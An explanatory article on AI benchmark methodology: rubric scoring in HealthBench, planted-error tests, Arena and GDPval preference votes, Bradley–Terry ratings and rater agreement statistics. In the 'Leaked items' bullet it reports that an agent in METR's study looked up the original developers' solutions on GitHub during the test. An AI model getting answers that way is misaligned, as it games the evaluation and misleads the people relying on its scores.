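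METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the complaints. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the results are for models that developers have since replaced. Acceptance also seemed to be improving more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence for this was weak and mostly disappeared when METR counted only models that had been the best at their release. The evidence that acceptance was lower than test scores is much stronger. An evaluator can look for a similar gap in any benchmark by taking a sample of answers that got full marks and asking an expert whether they would use them.

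### How a rubric produces a score

Medical advice is too varied for an answer key, so OpenAI used rubrics for HealthBench, which it released in 2025. It worked with 262 physicians on 5,000 conversations, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. AI generated some of the conversations, and others came from people deliberately looking for models' weaknesses. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark.

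Each criterion describes one thing an answer might do and carries positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. GPT-4.1 decides whether the answer meets it. The score is the total for the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the most points it could have earned. Here is an invented rubric for a question about sudden chest pain:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counts for |
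|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Asks when the pain began | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | No | 0 |
| Recommends a drug without asking about allergies | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The answer gets 4 points out of a possible 10, or 40%. If the physician had set the last penalty at 8 points, the same answer would have scored zero. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, criticizes HealthBench for giving no clear reason why one criterion carries more weight than another. The choice of weights can affect which model comes first. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues found in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that the rankings of ten models shifted with the weights.

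Adding up points also lets several minor strengths make up for a serious omission. *ClinConsensus* limits this by giving no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, but an answer could still meet 20 and miss the most important one.

Physicians did not always agree on whether an answer met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, usually two per case, and found that they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement could be due to chance, because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. OpenAI measured agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

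Differences in how strictly individual physicians marked explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 82% depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation made the odds that physicians disagreed about two and a half times as high, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A rubric writer can therefore reduce some of the disagreement by putting more information in the scenario, but missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

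The wording of a criterion can change the score too. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examines criteria that bundle several requirements. For example, if a 6-point criterion asks for "at least one of" three warnings, an answer with one warning gets all 6 points. If the warnings were separate criteria worth 2 points each, the same answer would get 2. Splitting these "at least one" criteria and regrading the same answers lowered scores by 8 to 16 points on the conversations that contained them. Splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores, because answers could now earn partial credit. When the same grader marked all six models, splitting every bundle moved their overall scores by less than 3 points and left their order unchanged. Bundling is therefore a bigger problem when judging whether a model is good enough than when judging which model is better.

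OpenAI has continued to build benchmarks this way. HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, covers consultations, documentation and medical research, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). It has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced a benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It has 1,215 conversations in eleven languages, and 39% of its 5,262 criteria are penalties.

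OpenAI also has evidence that does not depend on rubric scores. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers to health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared these with models' answers. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on qualities including accuracy and completeness. This suggests that the models' medical answers really are good, although OpenAI was evaluating its own product.

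### Errors that no criterion covers

A rubric rewards or penalizes only what its writer thought to include. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using medical answers written by OpenAI's o3 model. Another model inserted a single error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or an invented study, and left the rest of the text unchanged. The researchers then scored both versions with the same rubric. To check that the errors mattered, they had 12 clinical reviewers read 117 of the pairs. In 80% of their reviews, the reviewers judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

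On HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, the original and the damaged version most often got the same score. If a tie counts as half a win, the original beat the damaged version about 60% of the time on HealthBench, compared with 50% by chance. HealthBench Professional did barely better than chance, probably in part because its rubrics average only about two criteria per question. Some errors that the clinicians unanimously considered important, including wrong doses, were among the least likely to lower the score.

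A separate experiment with 490 pairs of true and false answers helps explain these ties. In some of its rubrics, most criteria named specific facts to check. When Farrow and colleagues removed those criteria, the share of ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. But a rubric writer cannot list every dose a model might get wrong.

Checking each claim in an answer against web searches caught many of the errors that the rubrics missed. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and nobody established how many of those flags were mistaken. The study shows that a high rubric score is poor evidence that an answer contains no dangerous mistake. It doesn't measure how often HealthBench misses errors in practice, because the planted errors may differ from the ones models make by themselves.

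Rubrics for fiction leave things out as well. For *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues asked 10 creative writing experts to assess 48 stories with 14 yes-or-no tests of qualities such as originality and character development. Stories by professional authors passed three to ten times as many tests as stories by the AI models of 2023, so the tests separated those two groups well. But a yes-or-no test gives the same mark to a fairly fresh idea and an astonishing one, so the rubric would be less useful for comparing two good writers. The rubric also had no test for whether a reader enjoyed the story.

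The publisher's rubric for tact could easily have the same weakness. It might award points for naming the main problem, pointing to a passage that shows it, and mentioning something specific that works. Comments could do all three and still recommend a change that would ruin the ending.

### Trying the test out

A small trial can reveal these problems while they are still easy to fix. The publisher could have two editors mark the same 30 sets of comments separately. If they agree on "points to a specific passage" but disagree on "has an encouraging tone", the second criterion needs an example or a clearer description. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that when criteria are vague, raters can interpret a rubric differently or fall back on an overall impression. The publisher could also use the planted-error method by adding one bad recommendation to each of 30 good sets of comments. If only 9 of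 the 30 lose points, the rubric needs a criterion for the quality of the recommendations.

A trial with several models can also reveal the following faults.

- **Wrong keys.** If the strongest models all give the same answer and the key marks it wrong, the key is the first thing to check. OpenAI found that coding benchmarks often contain tests that are too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. A different solution that also works can then fail.
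- **Leaked items.** Besides seeing questions in training, a model may find the answers during the test. In its 2025 study, METR caught the agent finding the original developers' solutions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and excluded those attempts. A leak usually shows up as a high score on public items and a lower score on new items of similar difficulty, which is what other researchers found with GSM-8K. Evaluators can prepare for this by keeping some items private.
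- **Prompt sensitivity.** Small changes in wording can change a model's answers. Running each question in several phrasings shows how much of a lead depends on the wording.
- **Ceiling effects.** When every model scores near the top, the test can no longer separate them. A model from the company OpenEvidence got the first perfect score on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, in September 2026, as reported by Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. Difficult items spread models out again, up to a point. In results that OpenAI published for seven of its models, scores ran from 83% to 93% on a part of HealthBench that used criteria validated by at least two physicians, and from 0% to 32% on the hardest conversations. A score of 0% is a problem too, because the test can't distinguish that model from a worse one.

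### Reporting the uncertainty

Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For a simple right-or-wrong test, the calculation takes one line. If a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* independent items right, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a model that scores 80% on 200 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many items.

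In the publisher's test of planted faults, Model A scored 82% and Model B 74%. If the results are treated as two unrelated samples, the margin on the 8-point difference is about 8.1 points, so the lead could just about be due to chance. But both models read the same passages, and those where both succeeded or both failed don't help show which is better. Suppose A found 30 faults that B missed, and B found 14 that A missed. The margin then falls to about 6.4 points, which gives an interval for the difference of 1.6 to 14.4 points. A's lead is probably real, although it may be small. This comparison requires keeping the result for each item as well as the totals.

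The formula also works only if the items are independent. If the 200 passages came from 20 books, ten from each, a model that handled one author's style poorly might fail several passages for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.2 between results on passages from the same book, the margin on a score of 80% would grow from 5.5 points to about 9.3. The publisher would then learn more by adding passages from new books than from the same 20.

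## Collecting preference judgments and turning them into ratings

A preference vote needs no answer key or rubric, but the evaluator still has to decide who votes, on which tasks, and how to turn the votes into ratings. On Arena, volunteers judge answers to their own questions. For GDPval, a benchmark released in 2025, OpenAI instead pays professionals to compare finished work from their own occupation, such as spreadsheets and slide decks.

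### Users' own prompts or set ones

People who write their own prompts know what they wanted from the answer. Their questions are also mostly new, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. Chiang and colleagues grouped Arena's prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest of which held only about 1% of the prompts.

The drawback is that the evaluator doesn't control what gets tested, and many prompts are too easy to show which of two models is better. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but 53.3% on movie recommendations.

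With set prompts, every model gets the same tasks, and the evaluator can make sure to include important cases. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations whose work happens mostly on a computer, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task went through about five reviews. The average task takes an expert around seven hours. In one example from the team's 2026 conference poster for *GDPval*, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a polished guide to managing reservations.

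These tasks are better specified than most real work, because the prompt supplies all the context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. They also excluded tasks that require proprietary software, confidential personal information or conversations with other people.

The publisher choosing an editing adviser can combine the two approaches by drawing a random sample of the drafts it received last year. The tasks then come from real use, and both models comment on the same drafts.

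### Volunteers, paid raters or experts

Volunteers cost little and can supply huge numbers of votes. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's volunteers to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models, so the ratings may not reflect what other people want. Some volunteers also vote carelessly, including one who typed "hi" 100 times.

To catch such users, the researchers compared each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tested this on 25 users they had identified as abnormal and 25 normal ones. A strict setting caught 13 of the abnormal users and wrongly flagged 1 normal user. A looser setting caught 21 and wrongly flagged 8.

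Paying raters lets the evaluator choose who they are, as the HUMAINE project does with a panel stratified by demographic group. But raters who earn a fixed fee per comparison have a reason to hurry.

Experts are worth their cost when an ordinary reader can't tell good work from bad. GDPval's graders judge work from their own occupation and spend over an hour on each comparison. Each model attempts the 220 tasks in GDPval's public subset three times, and three experts grade each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons, or about 2,000 hours of expert time per model. In January 2024, Arena's volunteers were casting about 2,000 votes every day or two.

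Who should rate the comments depends on what the publisher wants to know. Its writers, who preferred Model B in the first trial, know best which comments they would want to receive, but editors are probably better judges of whether the advice is right. So the publisher runs a second trial, in which its editors compare the two models' comments on sampled drafts.

### Pairs or numerical marks

Raters differ in how they use marks out of 10. If one editor gives nearly everything a 7 or an 8 and another ranges from 2 to 9, the second has far more influence on the average. A choice between two answers seems to contain less information than a mark, but each choice counts as one vote, whoever makes it.

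The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out how to build a scale from such choices in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He assumed that how good something seems to a judge varies around an average from one occasion to the next. The closer the averages of two things are, the more evenly judges' choices split between them, so an evaluator can estimate the distance between the averages from the split. Thurstone applied the method to qualities with no physical unit, including the seriousness of crimes.

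The method depends on judges being somewhat inconsistent. If every editor preferred Model A every time, the votes would show that A was better but not by how much.

The number of pairs also grows quickly as models are added. Ten models make 45 pairs, and the 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 made 90,951. Numerical marks need only one judgment per answer, and they can show that both answers are bad, whereas a vote only shows which is better. To give a vote more meaning, GDPval has experts compare each model's work with a professional's work on the same task, so a win means that an expert preferred the model's work to the professional's.

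### One overall choice or several

Asking one question per comparison is quick, and it lets raters decide how much each quality matters. But according to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), rankings built from such votes favour answers that seem helpful, and they put little pressure on models to be accurate, honest or safe.

Separate questions about accuracy, tone and usefulness could reveal these differences, but raters may not judge each quality separately. The psychologist Edward Thorndike reported in 1920 that army officers who rated a soldier highly on one trait tended to rate him highly on the rest, which he called a halo. An editor who likes a set of comments may similarly give them a high score for accuracy without checking.

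GDPval's experts make one choice and explain it in writing, which is a good compromise. Their explanations showed that Claude Opus 4.1 did best on visual matters such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. The most common reason for Claude's losses was that it had not fully followed the instructions, while for GPT-5 it was formatting errors. The win rates alone would not have shown this. Writing a one-sentence explanation would add little to the time the publisher's editors spend reading.

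### Ties, hidden names and length of conversation

Suppose the editors have to pick a winner every time, and Model A wins 180 of 300 votes. They may have seen a slight advantage for A in most pairs. Or they may have seen no difference in 240 pairs and picked at random, giving A about 120 votes, and preferred A in the other 60. If editors can declare a tie, the publisher can tell these two situations apart. But editors may also declare ties to avoid difficult decisions, and even a hesitant choice contains some information. Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", so its data can also distinguish two good answers from two useless ones.

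Both Arena and GDPval hide the models' names, since a rater who knows them may vote for a favorite company instead of the better answer. Raters can sometimes guess the model anyway. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. They removed the models' names from the files but didn't edit the text, because raters would then have been grading something the model had not written.

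A short conversation is quick to judge and keeps the comparison fair. In longer ones, Arena sends the same follow-up message to both models, although their answers may have diverged so much that it makes sense as a reply to only one of them. But a rater who stops after one answer can't reward a model for asking a useful question first, and GDPval's single requests have the same limitation. For an adviser that works with a writer over months, the publisher would learn more from longer trials but get far fewer judgments, perhaps one per writer per month.

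### GDPval's results

Experts who graded the same piece of work for GDPval agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Two people who picked winners by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so an individual verdict is fairly weak evidence. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

In the first results, from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first of seven models. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time (catastrophic about 3% of the time) and better than the human's 23% of the time.

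Scores then rose quickly. The 2026 poster put the best model at about 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed GPT-5.5 at 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

All these percentages count a tie as a success for the model. A model that won 40% of comparisons, tied 10% and lost 50% would reach 50%, which the GDPval team calls the parity line, even though experts preferred the human's work more often. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, shows the percentage of outright wins by default. How ties are counted matters less at 84.9%, because experts preferred the professional's work in only about 15% of comparisons. This is strong evidence that the model does well on clearly specified computer work, but GDPval does not test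 how well the model works out what a client needs.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

GDPval compares every model with the same human work, so a win rate is enough. Arena's models face different opponents, and winning 60% of votes against strong models is more impressive than winning 60% against weak ones. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, takes the opponents into account by giving each competitor a rating. On Arena's scale, the probability that Model A beats Model B is

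P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give a probability of 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. The 400 comes from chess, where Arpad Elo used the same curve to rate players.

The formula makes small leads easier to interpret. Arena's top text model in November 2026 was seven rating points ahead of the runner-up, so the formula predicts that it would win about 51% of their decisive votes. To measure that share to within one percentage point either way, Arena would need about 9,600 votes between the two models.

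For the publisher, the calculation runs in the other direction. The editors chose Model A in 180 of 300 votes, or 60%, so its odds of winning are 180/120 = 1.5. The rating gap is then

400 × log₁₀(1.5) ≈ 70 points.

A's 60% share of 300 votes has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 54.5% to 65.5%. The formula converts those two percentages to a rating gap of roughly 31 to 112 points. The editors as a group probably prefer A, but its lead could be anywhere from small to large.

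Votes by the same editor are not independent, and neither are passages from the same book. If ten editors cast 30 votes each, even a correlation of 0.05 among each editor's votes would widen the interval to about 9 to 136 points.

The second trial's result is compatible with the first, in which the writers preferred B by the same 60%, because the editors and the writers want different things from an adviser. Pooling all 700 votes would give B a small lead that didn't accurately describe either group's preferences.

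### Fitting ratings to many models

With more than two models, the ratings usually can't match every result exactly. Suppose the publisher adds Model C and collects 300 votes on each pair. A beats B in 180, B beats C in 180, and A beats C in 225. The first two results each imply a gap of 70.4 points, which would put A about 141 points above C and predict that A wins 69% of its votes against C. But A won 75%.

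The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which chooses the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. A computer starts with a guess and adjusts the ratings until no change improves the fit. Here it puts A 86 points above B, and B 86 points above C.

| Pair | Actual wins out of 300 | Wins predicted by the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 180 | 186 |
| B against C | 180 | 186 |
| A against C | 225 | 219 |

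Each individual prediction is slightly off, but the totals match. A won 405 votes, and the ratings predict 405. The gap between A and B grew from 70 points to 86 with no new votes on that pair, because their results against C also count as evidence. This is how Arena can rate two models that voters have seldom or never compared directly.

Votes determine only the gaps between ratings, so Arena has to fix one rating by hand. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analysed data in which Arena had set an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points.

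Arena originally used Elo's method, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game. That suits chess players, whose strength changes over time, but it makes less sense for a fixed version of a model, since old votes are as informative as new ones and their order shouldn't matter. Chiang and colleagues switched to fitting ratings to all the votes at once because this gives better statistical estimates.

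They also stopped pairing models purely at random and favoured pairs where one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. In their simulations, random pairing needed 54% more votes to estimate the win rates within pairs equally well, but only 5% more to estimate the ratings. To keep the favoured pairs from dominating the ratings, the calculation gives less weight to each vote on a pair that the site shows often.

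### Circular preferences

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one number per model is enough to predict every matchup. It therefore predicts that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C by an even larger margin. Voters' preferences may not follow this pattern. Suppose a third of the editors rank the three models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each editor is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. The best-fitting ratings are all equal, so they wrongly predict an even split for every pair.

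Arena's early data contained a small circle of this kind. Gemini Pro beat GPT-3.5 in 54% of their battles, GPT-3.5 beat Claude 2.1 in 51%, and Claude 2.1 beat Gemini Pro in 58%. The last result came from only 74 battles and had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the circle could easily be due to chance. An evaluator can look for real circles by comparing each pair's actual win rate with the predicted one, as in the table above. If large differences persist as votes accumulate, a single ranking doesn't accurately describe the voters' preferences.

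The confidence intervals that Chiang and colleagues chose remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. They measure how precisely the votes determine the best-fitting ratings, but not whether those ratings summarize the votes well.

### A changing mix of prompts

A rating also depends on what people ask. GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B 96.7% of the time on game programming and 53.3% of the time on movie recommendations. If half the prompts were about each topic, GPT-4 would win 75% of the votes and lead by 191 rating points. With the same models but only a fifth of the prompts about programming, it would win 62% and lead by 85.

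The same thing can happen on a live site when programmers move to another tool, or when a new image feature attracts different users. To compare ratings from two months, an evaluator needs to hold the mix of topics steady, either by rating each topic separately or by weighting the topics in fixed proportions. The publisher can do this by fixing the proportions of memoirs, crime novels and other genres before the trial.

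### Ties on easy questions

The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for ties. Huang and colleagues explain that Arena handles them by counting each win twice and each tie as one win and one loss. A tie therefore pulls the two models' ratings together, as if the voter had found the models equally good.

How ties are counted can have a large effect on ratings. Suppose the editors could declare ties, and A won 120 votes, B won 60, and 120 were ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives A 60% of the votes and a lead of 70 points. Leaving them out gives A 120 of 180 votes, or 67%, and a lead of 120 points.

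*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that draws mostly reflect the question. The researchers examined about 160,000 battles from three sets of Arena votes, on chatbots, search tools and models that read images. Between 30% and 40% of the battles were draws. They went through the votes in order and tried to predict each result from the ratings so far. When they stopped adjusting ratings after a draw, their predictions improved by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system, even though they still had to predict the draws. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made no difference.

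They then had GPT-4.1 label 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on the chance of a draw, which is surprising if a draw means that the models are equally good.

The improvement is small in practical terms. For the Bradley–Terry model on the search data, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. The study is stronger evidence against treating every tie as a sign of equal ability than it is for discarding ties. If two advisers both catch a missing verb, the tie doesn't show which would be better with a difficult chapter, but it does show that a writer with simple drafts could use either.

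### Rank spread

Until November 2025, Arena gave each model the best rank that its margin of error allowed. This favoured new models, whose few votes left them with wide intervals. LMArena, as the company was then called, replaced this with two figures. The raw rank is the model's place when all the models are in order of rating. The rank spread runs from its best possible rank to its worst:

- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval is above this model's interval.
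- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

Here are five models with invented ratings:

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1,500 | 1,494–1,506 | 1 | 1–2 |
| W | 1,490 | 1,480–1,500 | 2 | 1–5 |
| X | 1,485 | 1,478–1,492 | 3 | 2–5 |
| Y | 1,480 | 1,472–1,488 | 4 | 2–5 |
| Z | 1,474 | 1,466–1,482 | 5 | 2–5 |

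Model X has a raw rank of 3. Only V's interval is entirely above X's, so X's best rank is 2. The intervals of all four other models reach above 1,478, so X's worst rank is 5. Model W could rank anywhere from first to last.

The spread helps readers avoid making too much of the difference between second and fourth place, but it is less useful for comparing two models. LMArena calls two models tied if their spreads overlap. V and X are therefore tied because both spreads include rank 2, even though V's interval is entirely above X's. For someone choosing between V and X, the ratings and intervals are a better guide, and the votes that compared the two directly are better still.

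### How style control works

Voters tend to favour longer and more heavily formatted answers, for reasons that don't always have to do with quality. Arena's style control estimates how much this affects the ratings and subtracts it. The ranking code that LMArena published adds extra terms to the Bradley–Terry model for features of the two answers. With length as the only feature, the formula becomes

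P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + b × d)/400)),

where d is how much longer A's answer is and b is the number of points that extra length is worth. The computer estimates b at the same time as the ratings, from all the votes together.

In the publisher's trial, suppose A's comments were longer in 200 of the 300 pairs and B's were longer in the other 100. For simplicity, let d be 1 when A's comments are longer and −1 when they are shorter. A won 135 of the 200 pairs where it wrote more (67.5%, a lead of 127 points) and 45 of the 100 where it wrote less (45%, a deficit of 35 points). The style-controlled gap is the midpoint of these two results, a lead of 46 points, and being longer is worth 81 points. At equal length, A would win about 57% of the votes. Its lead is smaller than the original 70 points and much less certain, with an interval of about 3 to 89 points.

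The calculation works only because Model A's comment was sometimes the shorter of the two. If its comments had been longer by the same amount in all 300 pairs, no statistical method could have separated the effect of length from the effect of being Model A.

Style control can also remove too much. If A's comments were longer because they found more faults, the extra length was part of what made them useful, and the adjusted rating penalizes A for it. The adjusted and unadjusted ratings measure different things, so the publisher should look at both.

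### How few votes can change the top rank

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to remove from a leaderboard to change which model came first. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted all the ratings to confirm that the order had changed.

In one set of 57,477 votes released by Arena, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. Removing three changed the top five. The two votes were upsets in which one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have a large effect on ratings because they are unexpected. If the ratings give a model a 95% chance of winning and it loses, its rating falls almost twice as much as it would after a loss to an equal opponent.

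| Votes or games | Number removed to change first place | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| WebDev Arena (websites) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human raters | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

This is a worst case, because Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes. Losing two votes at random would almost never matter. The basketball result shows that the weakness isn't peculiar to AI or to careless volunteers. Whenever two competitors are almost level, a few results can decide which is ahead. Arena's intervals give some protection, but the researchers also found models that were alone in first place after allowing for uncertainty, and lost that position when a few votes were removed.

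MT-Bench was much more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because of its 80 carefully written questions and expert raters. That is plausible, but MT-Bench included only six models, and the top two, GPT-4 and an early Claude, may simply have differed more in quality. A fair test would have expert raters compare the same closely matched models as the volunteers did.

The researchers recommend asking voters how confident they are, filtering out prompts that can't separate good models, and checking the quality of votes. The publisher could easily do the first by letting each editor mark a preference as slight or strong. It should also rerun its calculation without the few most influential votes. With A ahead 180 to 120, 31 votes would have to switch for B to take the lead, so a couple of odd verdicts would not change the choice.

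## How far human judges agree

A preference rating can be precise even if the voters disagree about almost every pair, because thousands of votes average out to a stable number. To measure disagreement, an evaluator has to show several people the same pair. Arena's votes can't show this, since each visitor judges their own conversation. The publisher can have two of its editors choose between Model A and Model B on the same 100 pairs of comments.

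### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose the editors' choices look like this:

| | Second editor picks A | Second editor picks B |
|---|---|---|
| First editor picks A | 45 | 15 |
| First editor picks B | 15 | 25 |

Two editors agree on 70 of the 100 pairs, so their raw agreement is 70%, but some of that is chance. Each editor picks A 60% of the time. Two people choosing at random at that rate would both pick A in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and both pick B in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so they would agree on 52% of pairs.

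Cohen's kappa, which the American psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The editors' kappa was a little over a third. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites a common convention that strong agreement starts at 0.60. The HealthBench physicians agreed more often than these editors, but their kappa is slightly lower, at roughly 0.36.

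Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use what they remember about a user, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, yet their kappa was 0, because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. An evaluator should report raw agreement, kappa, and how often each annotator gave each answer.

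Published agreement rates are hard to compare. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists earlier figures of 73% to 77% for text summaries, 63% for the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot answers, and 60% for music. GDPval's 71% is within that range. How a study counts ties can also change its figure a lot. *Style Over Substance* (2023) points out that one well-known figure for agreement between AI judges and people drops from about 80% to about 60% when the calculation includes ties and inconsistent votes.

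### Averaging several raters

One editor's verdict may be unreliable, but the publisher can average several. Suppose editors mark each set of comments out of 10, and a single editor's reliability is 0.4, meaning that the marks of any two editors have a correlation of 0.4. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters:

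reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

where *r* is the reliability of one rater. For five editors, that is 5 × 0.4 / (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 2 / 2.6 = 0.77. Averaging helps because editors make different mistakes. If one misreads a passage and another is in a bad mood, their errors partly cancel, while the quality that they both noticed stays in the average. The gains shrink as the panel grows. Ten editors reach 0.87, and getting to 0.90 takes 14.

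Broukhim and colleagues had 94 people rate pairs of answers to 100 prompts, with some reading the answers and others listening to them. A single reader's ratings had a reliability of 0.24, which is poor. Averaging the ratings of about nine readers raised it to 0.74.

With enough raters, the average judgment can be almost perfectly repeatable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about where to place advertisements in chatbot answers, split its human judgments into random halves and estimated people's preferences separately from each. The split-half reliability was about 0.97.

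### Errors that raters share

The Spearman–Brown formula treats any quality that raters respond to in common as part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Averaging does not remove a mistake that all the raters make. Suppose a set of comments deserves a 6, but every editor adds a point because it is long. Each editor's mark also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 2. The average of five editors will be around 7, give or take 0.9. With 100 editors, the random error shrinks to about 0.2, but the average will still be around 7.

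A split-half test won't reveal a bias that raters share, because both halves contain it. The evaluator has to change something other than the number of raters. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, people gave higher marks to whichever answer came second. Showing half of the raters the answers in the opposite order balances out that effect.

In the same study, two reliable averages disagreed. Listeners and readers judged the same words, and the listeners' average, at 0.81, was even more reliable than the readers'. But the two groups preferred the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give. Many of the pairs were close, and the groups agreed more often when one answer was clearly ahead. Still, an evaluator choosing a voice assistant should not rely on votes from people who read its answers.

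### How consistent people are with themselves

People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of these choices without seeing their earlier picks. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

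The judges were more consistent when they had originally called an answer "much better" (74%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59%). With so few repeats, that difference could be due to chance, though it is in the expected direction. The researchers tested their own model only on the strong preferences. That may not be possible when comparing two closely matched models, because most of the preferences could be slight.

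Descriptive questions may be easier to answer consistently. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, their ratings changed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average.

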